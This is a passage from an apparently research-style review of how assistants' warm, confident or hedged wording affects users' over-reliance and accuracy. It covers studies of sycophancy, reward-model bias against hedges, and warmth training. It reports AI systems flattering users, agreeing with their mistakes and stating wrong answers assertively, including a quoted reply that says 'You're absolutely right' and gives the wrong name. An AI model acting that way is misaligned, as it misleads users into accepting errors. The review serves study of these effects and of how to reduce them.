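| Shifted towards the participant's view | 4.09 | 3.55 |

Compliments made the balanced chatbot seem more authentic and the agreeable one seem less authentic (p = .033 for the difference between these effects). Twenty-six participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot that paid compliments wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". When the chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, some participants thought they had won it over with good arguments.

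In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people "can often recognize excessive flattery" but are less likely to detect subtle changes of opinion expressed in a neutral tone. If this finding holds more widely, removing compliments from a sycophantic assistant could make its sycophancy harder to notice. A developer who wanted to reduce over-reliance would therefore need to address the assistant's agreement with users as well as its tone.

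The evidence on trust is less direct. Sun and Wang used a statistical model in which the chatbot's behaviour affects how authentic it seems, which in turn affects trust. Compliments also gave participants a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 compared with 3.56), which was associated with greater trust. Compliments might therefore increase trust through this sense of contact while reducing it by making the chatbot seem less authentic.

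The experiment didn't completely separate compliments from agreement. The instructions for the complimentary chatbots included "You're absolutely right!" as an example, even for the version that was supposed to stay balanced. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher than the others on a scale that covered compliments, warmth and friendliness (4.97 compared with 4.81). Because the conversations were about opinions, the results don't show whether compliments would lead people to accept factual errors.

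An assistant can lose users' trust by agreeing with their factual errors. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used a model that agreed with them even when this meant giving false information. These participants chose to trust the model 58% of the time, less often than those who used a standard model, and their trust ratings fell during the task. An experiment that made an assistant both friendlier and more agreeable could therefore find little change in trust because the two effects offset each other.

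### Supportive advice and risk

A friendly tone might matter less when a mistake would be serious. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington student thesis by Su, tested this with 227 people. They read about a woman called Anna asking an AI chatbot about either a security alert on her Google account or wearing a mask on the bus. Each story had a high-risk and a low-risk version. The chatbot replied in either a precise style, with a short list of steps, or a supportive style, which acknowledged Anna's worries and asked about her situation.

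Participants rated two kinds of trust from 1 to 7. Affective trust is the feeling that the AI is caring and easy to confide in, and cognitive trust is confidence in its competence. The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points. It lowered cognitive trust by 0.26 points, though this drop could be due to chance (p = .079).

Cognitive trust predicted whether participants said they would follow the advice in both the high-risk and low-risk stories, while affective trust predicted it only in the low-risk ones. This suggests that feeling cared for could influence minor decisions more than serious ones, which would limit the harm from a warm but mistaken assistant. However, the finding is a correlation between trust and intentions, so it doesn't show that the supportive style itself made anyone more likely to follow the advice.

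The two styles differed in length and content as well as warmth. In the security story, the precise reply has 47 words and the supportive one about 225. The supportive reply also asks Anna questions and offers to create a personalized plan. The stories also differed in more than risk, because Anna was a student in the low-risk ones and at least 60 in the high-risk ones. All the advice was sensible, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance.

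### Speaking aloud and saying "I"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) studied two changes that can make an assistant seem more human without making it friendlier. In their experiment, 2,165 Americans asked a simulated AI system prepared questions, 20 in all, about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical.

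Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more humanlike, but by less than one point on a 25-point scale. The voice didn't affect how trustworthy they rated the system overall, and they were generally no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

The word "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" may make a system sound like an expert on medication but make career advice sound like a personal opinion. The opposite effects are a reason not to assume that first-person wording always makes an assistant more believable.

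Cohn and colleagues recommend using a voice only when a model is likely to be accurate, and considering alternatives to the pronoun "I". The evidence for the first recommendation is stronger, because the voice had an effect across topics. But the experiment doesn't show that either a voice or "I" made people accept more wrong answers, because it recorded ratings and didn't compare right answers with wrong ones.

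The effects of humanlike design may also vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,500 people in ten countries had open-ended conversations with a chatbot. A more humanlike design made people attribute more human qualities to the chatbot in every country, but some design choices that increased trust in one country reduced it in another. Results from Britain or the United States may therefore be a poor guide to how users elsewhere would respond to a warm assistant.

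### How much difference could warm wording make?

Only Yazan and colleagues compared how often people accepted wrong answers from a warm and a neutral assistant that gave the same information. Their estimate implies that someone who would accept half of the neutral assistant's wrong answers would accept 67% of the warm assistant's. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, at about 52% to 80%.

The estimate for all answers is probably a better guide, because it uses twice as much data and corresponds to the researchers' prediction. It implies a smaller increase, from 50% to 62%, with an interval of 48% to 73% around the 62%. The average increase across a group of users would be smaller still, because some people nearly always follow a chatbot and others nearly never do, so wording can change their behaviour only slightly. A modest increase in over-reliance therefore seems plausible, but the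 evidence is also consistent with no increase.

Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't always make users less accurate. Suppose a user accepts 80% of a neutral assistant's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and finds the right answer half the time when she rejects the assistant's. If warmth had the effects that Yazan and colleagues estimated separately for right and wrong answers, she would accept about 89% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. This would make her more accurate if more than about two thirds of the assistant's answers were right, and less accurate otherwise.

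It isn't clear which users are most susceptible to over-reliance caused by warm wording. There are hints in Su's results that warmth matters more when little is at stake, but risk did not significantly change the effect of the supportive style. Rahman and colleagues found signs that people with less investment expertise were more easily influenced by AI advice, whatever its style.

There is also little evidence about repeated use of warm assistants. Yazan and colleagues' whole study took participants about 20 minutes on average, and those in Sun and Wang's study chatted for about six minutes. Over months, users might stop noticing phrases like "Amazing question!", or they might grow attached to the assistant and become less willing to doubt it.

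Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers became more persuasive when they had a track record of being helpful. If a friendly tone encourages people to keep using an assistant that is usually right, they may come to trust it enough to accept its occasional mistakes. Researchers can't test this in a single short session, because participants have no time to build that trust.

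## How training produces confident and warm replies, and what it does to accuracy

An assistant's style comes mostly from training, and training that makes its replies sound more confident or warmer can also change how often they are right.

### From raters' choices to a model's habits

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then usually train it on examples of good replies, and after that on people's preferences. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen replies higher than the rejected ones. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before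 this stage. They use the reward model because raters couldn't read all the replies that the assistant produces during training.

Suppose an assistant doesn't know when a museum closes. Half the time it writes "The museum closes at six", and half the time "I think the museum closes at six". The raters don't know either, but 55% of them choose the first version because it reads better. In the standard method, the reward model learns a gap between the two scores that matches this split, which here is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If training then reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds that the assistant uses the first version change like this:

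new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. With a β of 0.1, the odds of the assistant leaving out "I think" rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it leaves the phrase out 88% of the time. With a β of 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. Training amplifies the raters' 55–45 preference because it pushes the assistant towards whichever version scores higher. The assistant then sounds more certain about when the museum closes, but has no more information about it.

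Real training stops short of this optimum, and raters also reward right answers when they recognise them. But a model can leave out "I think" even when it can't produce the right answer.

### Do raters favour assured wording?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors in replies from five models. The models wrote some replies under a hidden instruction to be cautious, some under a hidden instruction to be authoritative, and some under neither. The researchers then checked a sample of roughly 60 replies in each style themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

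| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the style that contained the most, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, and the samples are small, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. Raters who miss errors in confident replies can't penalise them, so training on their choices would do little to discourage such errors.

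Other crowdworkers rated the replies for overall quality, and the more assertive replies tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that assertive wording raised the ratings, because good replies may sound more assured.

An "assured" reply may be little more than one without hedges. Zhou and colleagues examined the preference data used to train one publicly available reward model, and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confidence phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). On average, the reward model scored plain openings such as "The answer is" at 4.03, openings with a confidence phrase at 0.82 and hedged openings at −1.86. Training on such scores would push an assistant towards plain assertions, which readers tend to take as confident, rather than towards phrases like "I'm certain".

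### Has the bias persisted?

Reward models can favour replies that state high confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to replies from a standard test set that pairs a better reply with a worse one. Reward models consistently scored the same reply higher when the number was high, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair. The researchers also asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models that had been through preference training gave mostly high numbers, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider range.

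In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, and still found a bias against hedges in all five. The models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it began "The answer is" than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the researchers added the hedge only to the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average. They didn't test confidence phrases such as "definitely".

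Reward models may exaggerate human tastes as well as copy them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that these models chose vague and jargon-heavy replies much more often than people did.

Developers can reduce these biases. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high stated confidence on better replies and low stated confidence on worse ones. On a set of maths problems, an assistant trained with this model had a 6.44-point smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than one given ordinary preference training, and it got slightly more answers right. Fein and colleagues found the pattern inside each reward model that corresponded to hedging and removed it. This reduced the penalty for hedges without making the models noticeably worse at ranking replies overall.

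Overconfidence can also have causes other than raters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models mainly on maths problems, where a program can check the answers without anyone rating the style. Of the reward schemes compared, the one that rewarded only correctness generally produced the most overconfident models. Under that scheme, a wrong answer gets the same reward whatever the model's stated confidence. Other schemes used the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.40 if its stated confidence is always 100%, but 0.24 if it is always 60%.

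Preference training doesn't always make a model more confident, either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that it left a small Llama model's stated confidence and accuracy unchanged. But when they added a penalty for long replies, the model wrote shorter replies, became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. They explain that a penalty on one feature leaves the rewards for other features in place, so training reinforces those instead. A developer who penalised "definitely" during training could likewise end up with more of some other persuasive feature, such as flattery. They recommend tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy together.

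Models give most of their wrong answers without a hedge (75.3% in *Wrong with Confidence*, 2026). In that study, hedged answers were wrong more often than the rest (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 56%. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used assertive wording. If that is typical, a rule against confidence phrases would leave nearly all wrong answers unchanged.

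### Training models to be warm

The best-known evidence that a change of style can reduce accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of all 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions asked for empathetic, reassuring messages "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", without changing the facts.

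The researchers then trained GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no raters or reward models at this stage, so the experiment tests warmth training on its own.

Both the original and the warm models answered questions from four tests. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human judgements.

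| Test | What it covers | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test and model. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract are above all four averages in the table, so they presumably come from the worst-affected models and conditions.

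Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The gap was 6.8 points when the user did neither, so sycophancy seems to account for only about four of the 11 points.

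### Was warmth the cause?

Training on new examples can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

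The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Training on these conversations therefore didn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

But the warm and cold replies differed in more than warmth. The instructions for the cold replies also called for concise, direct messages focused on information, while the instructions for the warm replies told GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, which is close to agreeing with them. Training may therefore have taught the cold models to be direct and the warm models to agree.

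*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) objects more directly. Using controls trained on the same kind of ChatGPT conversations, it concludes that much of the loss in accuracy came from how those conversations differ from a model's usual output. If training on the original replies raised errors by 5 points, for example, and training on warm rewrites raised them by 7, only 2 points would be due to the rewriting. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm models with untrained and cold ones, but they don't report the comparison needed to measure this, with a model trained on the original replies.

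The cold models are evidence against this objection, because they learned from the same conversations and mostly didn't get worse, though learning to be direct may have made up for the damage. The later paper also found that using reinforcement learning to make models more empathetic weakened their recall of facts. However, the effects of warmth varied with the task, the model and the training method. Warmth training can reduce accuracy, but 7.43 points is a poor estimate of its effect on a different model trained on different data.

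### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Developers can also make an assistant warmer without training it, by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that a model receives before a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Accuracy sometimes fell, but less than it did with training and less consistently across models and tests. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, occurred when users suggested a wrong answer.

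Asking for accuracy can have side effects too. In *FIGS* (2026), prompts that stressed accuracy reduced sycophancy by 22 to 65 points in four assistants, but even a three-sentence version led three of the four into what the paper calls the "paternalism trap". A prompt that stressed accuracy but explicitly allowed warmth made this problem less common and still reduced sycophancy, so an assistant can become less sycophantic without losing its friendly tone.

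### Two ways a style can mislead

A style can mislead users by changing how they treat an answer. In their separate review of over-reliance, Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may mistake stylistic polish for reliability. A Penn State study described by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* found that people put more trust in more conversational chatbots, even when those chatbots gave false information. Training a model to adopt a style can also mislead users by making its answers less accurate, as warmth training did.

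The table shows how the two effects could combine for a hypothetical assistant. It normally gets 20 answers in every 100 wrong, and users accept 60% of those wrong answers. Persuasive wording raises that share to 68%, and training for the style adds 7.4 wrong answers per 100, the same increase as in the warmth study.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted per 100 answers |
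|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | 20 | 60% | 12.0 |
| Style changes how users respond | 20 | 68% | 13.6 |
| Style changes the answers | 27.4 | 60% | 16.4 |
| Both | 27.4 | 68% | 18.6 |

In the third row, over-reliance is still 60%, but users accept about four more wrong answers per 100 than with the neutral style. An experiment like Yazan and colleagues', which gave every participant the same answers in different wordings, could not detect this harm.

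Deleting phrases from a finished reply can help only with the first problem. The 2025 version of the warmth study includes a warm model's reply to a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The reply contains an apology for a mix-up and the phrase "You're absolutely right", and gives the answer as John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. Removing the apology and the praise would not correct the name.

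A style rule might affect the answer if the developer applied it earlier, in training or in the system prompt. Language models write a reply piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, so a model that opens with "You're absolutely right" may be more likely to continue by agreeing. Preventing that opening could change what follows. It could also make the answer worse, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. A developer can check without recruiting users, by giving the model questions with known answers before and after the change, including some in which the user is upset or mistaken.

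## How people check answers, and how wording compares with other influences

A wrong answer misleads users only if they miss the mistake. Whether they notice it depends on what they already know, how much effort they put into checking and what else the reply contains, as well as on the assistant's tone.

### Why errors pass unnoticed

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues in his truth-default theory that people believe what others say unless something gives them a reason to doubt it. He explains in *When to believe lies* that people could hardly communicate if they had to assess the truth of everything they heard. In hundreds of lie-detection experiments, participants were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed speakers more often than they doubted them, even when the researchers had warned them about lies.

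Levine calls whatever breaks this default a trigger. *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (Targow, 2020), a filing in a California murder case, quotes several of his examples, including a motive to lie, a suspicious manner and a statement the listener already knows is false.

If Levine's theory is right, adding "definitely" to a plain answer should change little, because the user already believes it. "I'm not sure" could prompt the user to doubt the answer. So could "honestly", which should also arouse suspicion in someone who had no doubts, according to Grice's maxims. Levine writes on his website that researchers have tested and replicated all the theory's major claims. But he developed it to explain lies between people, and an assistant's errors are usually mistakes rather than lies.

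In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival theory, which holds that people weigh whatever information they have, much as Bayes' theorem prescribes. The two theories often predict the same behaviour, so either could explain why a user believes a wrong answer.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which the way a message persuades people depends on how hard they think about it. People who are willing and able to think about the message weigh its arguments, while others rely more on surface cues, such as whether the speaker sounds expert. A phrase like "I'm certain" should therefore have the most effect on a tired user with a deadline and the least on an expert making an important decision.

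People also tend to believe statements more when they are easy to read, an effect psychologists attribute to fluency. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and participants judged the easily readable statements true more often. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, which makes it easier to process, made it seem truer even to people who knew the correct fact. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), which examines how people judge AI-generated text, describes a related "Fluency Trap", in which people judge a text's origin by its detail and fluency instead of checking its source. If fluency persuades people, a well-written wrong answer should convince them whether or not it includes words like "definitely".

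Only the elaboration likelihood model clearly predicts that adding a confidence phrase to a plain answer will make people believe it more, mainly when they aren't thinking hard. An experiment could test this by giving some participants plenty of time and a prize for correct answers. The model predicts that confidence phrases would influence this group less than they influence the other participants. Truth-default theory predicts little difference between the groups unless the prize gives people a reason to doubt the answers. On the fluency account, a polished wrong answer could still feel true to people who have the time and the prize.

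### Trust that starts high

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people trust an assistant from the start and lose that trust only when they see it fail. In one experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them from an AI model. For some students the model was right on all of the first four, and for others it was wrong on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer in which students had an average confidence of 95%.

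Some students discussed the questions with the model, which was instructed to be as persuasive as possible. When students learned the correct answer after each question, the model talked 67% of them out of their last right answer if it had been right earlier, and 21% if it had been wrong earlier. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who didn't learn the correct answers therefore trusted the model no less after it had been wrong, although their instructions had said that the adviser might be wrong.

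This fits truth-default theory, since the feedback gave students a reason for doubt that they otherwise lacked. The evidence on the elaboration likelihood model is mixed. In an earlier experiment, the researchers predicted that a bad record would make students think harder, giving true claims an advantage over false ones, but they found no such pattern. However, people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, which is consistent with the model.

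Other students, who were confident of a different answer, saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer. This persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The conversations added arguments, rhetoric and flattery, so the experiment can't show which made them more persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

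Presentation may also convince people who have no answer of their own. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 14 of 16 people seeking help with software assumed an assistant was right because its response was well formatted. One participant trusted ChatGPT's instructions even when they mentioned a "Zigzag" menu option that didn't exist. This fits the fluency account, but the study didn't compare well-formatted answers with badly formatted ones.

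### What over-reliant users do

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with an assistant that gave plausible false information, in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt, and could use a search engine. The assistant defended the planted errors when participants challenged them.

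In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without it. The assistant recommended a wrong ranking. The researchers measured how far each ranking was from the experts' ranking. For each participant, they subtracted the distance without the assistant from the distance with it, then rescaled these differences from 0 to 1. A score of 0 therefore belongs to the participant whom the assistant harmed least or helped most, and that participant may still have relied on it.

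In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article. The assistant had introduced 11 errors, such as saying that sneezing flushes out cells rather than particles. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with an assistant that gave 20 false details, including wrong admission prices. The score for both tasks was the share of planted errors that ended up in the finished work, so a participant could get a low score either by spotting the errors or by writing very little.

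A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers split these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They found five patterns of behaviour linked to over-reliance.

| Behaviour | Task | Participants with high over-reliance | Participants with low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Copied five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
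| Reading the task first | Article and trip | — | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Returning to the assistant | Ranking | Looked at its answer before each choice | Read its answer, then made several choices on their own |
| Navigating and editing | Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Pausing before a follow-up question | Ranking | Hesitated and questioned the assistant, but then accepted its answer | — |

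These are correlations, so they don't show that copying less would make someone more careful. Time pressure, low motivation or ignorance of the subject could cause both the behaviour and the errors. The measure also partly captures copying itself, because someone who pastes a whole paragraph pastes any errors in it. The researchers didn't vary the assistant's tone, so the study can't show whether confident or friendly wording encourages any of these behaviours.

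The last pattern shows that doubting an answer may not be enough. One participant who told the assistant why they disagreed reported that "it convinced me". Asking the assistant to defend its answer is a poor check if it repeats the mistake with a new justification. Similarly, in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one tool that could help them check answers, yet they agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong.

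### Doubting, checking and relying

People who consult an assistant on an organization's own website may assume that the organization has checked the assistant's answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people respond when such systems invent information. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A customer may doubt a chatbot's account of a refund policy but be too busy to look up the policy, or may look it up and misread it.

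Little is known about how often people doubt or check invented answers from these systems. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of organization-backed advisers, so they drew mainly on research into search engines, medical questions and other tasks. By their classification, all 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. A drop in reliance could mean either that people checked more or that they became warier of every answer.

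Blanchard and colleagues found the most reliable benefits when a reply made it easier to check for errors, for example by giving sources. People might also be warier of error-prone subjects, such as prices or medical advice, but no study in the review tested this by comparing different kinds of content. The researchers add that an organization may undermine its own warning by advertising its assistant as reliable.

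People may not check a chatbot's answer even when checking would be easy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

The review also includes an experiment on politeness, which is close to warmth. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025) gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that sometimes invented answers, and found that politeness helped users resist these errors. Yazan and colleagues' results point the other way, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming that pleasant wording causes over-reliance.

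### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how the contents of a reply affect whether people accept it. Each of the 308 American participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta got half of them wrong. Its replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

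| What the reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, which would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with earlier research on AI explanations.

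Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People's sensitivity to whether an answer was right (d′) was about −0.33 without sources, which is worse than chance, and about 0.15 with them, which is only slightly better than chance. The links were real and mostly accurate, so the benefit may not extend to an assistant that cites bad sources.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. Those who did still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when people had links but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person who checks. Some may also have treated links as a sign of quality, since participants said that links made answers more credible and that a missing link was a "red flag".

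Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though a close reading would have exposed the error, and 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't added the contradictions themselves, so the three questions could have differed from the rest in other ways.

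An explanation can persuade someone who never checks it. Replacing confidence phrases with reasons might therefore do little to reduce over-reliance unless the user can test those reasons or look at a source.

### Citations, highlighting and warnings

Citations can increase trust without making people more discerning. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers less when the citations were random rather than relevant. In the six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues, people who opened a source adopted 58% of answers when the source supported them and 16% when it was unrelated, which illustrates why citations are more useful when people read them.

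An assistant could also mark the doubtful parts of an answer or leave them out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared these approaches in a study of 148 employees of one company. Participants read AI-written biographies of little-known people and then judged whether a statement about each person was true, which they could check on Wikipedia. About 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong.

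Participants judged 78% of the statements correctly with the original biographies, 66% when the researchers highlighted the doubtful parts, 86% when they removed those parts, and 90% when they made them vaguer (such as "another country" instead of "Paris"). Only the differences between highlighting and the last two approaches were statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that highlighting was worse than doing nothing. None of the approaches had a detectable effect on how often people opened the Wikipedia link.

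Removing doubtful passages from the biography also kept readers from seeing some false claims, so their higher scores don't show that they became better at judging AI answers. Do and Geyer relied on people to identify the false facts. A real assistant would have to find them itself, and would sometimes remove true ones.

General warnings have the weakest record in Blanchard and colleagues' review. In a trial with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their trust in AI generally but not the influence of particular false claims. Specific information was more promising. Describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task.

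Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left users to work out the answer themselves. Blanchard and colleagues report that each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but that people generally got no better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Some became more confident after making a poor decision.

### Which effects can be compared?

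The 2025 experiment on explanations and sources measured the same outcome as Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment on hedges. Both used two-option questions, and the AI answered half of them incorrectly.

| Change to the reply | Effect on wrong answers accepted | Effect on right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation added to a bare answer | +5 points | +11 points |
| Sources added to a bare answer | −10 points | +6 points |
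| Sources added to an explained answer | −6 points | +2 points |
| "I'm not sure" instead of a plain opening | −8 points | −3 points |
| "It's not clear" instead of a plain opening | −15 points | −12 points |

Adding sources is the only change in the table that reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. Small differences between rows mean little, because the experiments used different questions and participants could search the web only in the earlier one.

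The table has no rows for "honestly" or "definitely" because no such experiment has tested them. It also leaves out warmth, because Yazan and colleagues estimated a change in odds on questions with four options. Their estimate is also too uncertain to rank warmth against other influences. For example, the figures for explanations correspond to multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 1.3, which is within the 95% confidence interval for warmth.

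The other studies measured different things. The citation study recorded trust ratings, so it can't show whether citations affect behaviour more than hedges do. Do and Geyer combined judgements of true and false statements into one score, and two of their approaches changed the facts in the text. The students in Jones and colleagues' largest experiment were already very confident of the right answer, which made them harder to mislead than people with no answer in mind. Liu and colleagues' scores measure how much false material remained in a piece of work, not what caused a participant to keep it.

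### Measuring over-reliance in everyday use

Laboratory studies record whether someone accepts an answer the researchers know is wrong. Acceptance is harder to measure outside the laboratory, where a user may ask ten questions, use half of one reply and never say what she decided.

In their review, Ibrahim and colleagues propose combining several measures. A developer could track how much of an assistant's output users adopt over a whole conversation. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, would measure how much they altered a draft before using it. Follow-up questions and clicks on sources would show some of their attempts to check the output. For advice about careers or health, researchers could ask users days or weeks later whether they had achieved what they wanted.

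None of these measures can show over-reliance unless we also know whether the answer was right. If an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right and a user copies all 100 without editing, she over-relies five times, but a log of her copying would look the same for every answer. The assistant in Liu and colleagues' study had errors planted throughout its work, so frequent copying was a much stronger sign of over-reliance there than it would be with an accurate assistant.

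Logs also don't record what users do elsewhere. A user who doesn't click on a link may already know the answer, check it in another browser or ask a colleague. A user who opens five links may misread them all. A user's final text doesn't necessarily show what she believes either, since she may copy an answer just to finish an assignment.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore also recommend controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers can compare how often people accept answers with how often those answers are right. To measure a phrase's effect in a real product, a developer could randomly show it to some users and not others, then identify wrong answers and compare how the two groups used them. The developer would still need a way to learn which answers users accepted.

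Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use people's behaviour to decide when to help them. If someone repeatedly pastes long passages, it could highlight the names and numbers to check. The researchers warn that the same behaviour can mean different things for different users, and that they don't yet have enough data to predict over-reliance. A system that treated every fast worker as careless would interrupt many people who had good reason to accept the answer.

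## What developers' style rules say, and the reasons they give

Developers can change an assistant's wording without waiting for experiments on users. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid three words, and OpenAI has published guidance on when its models should express doubt.

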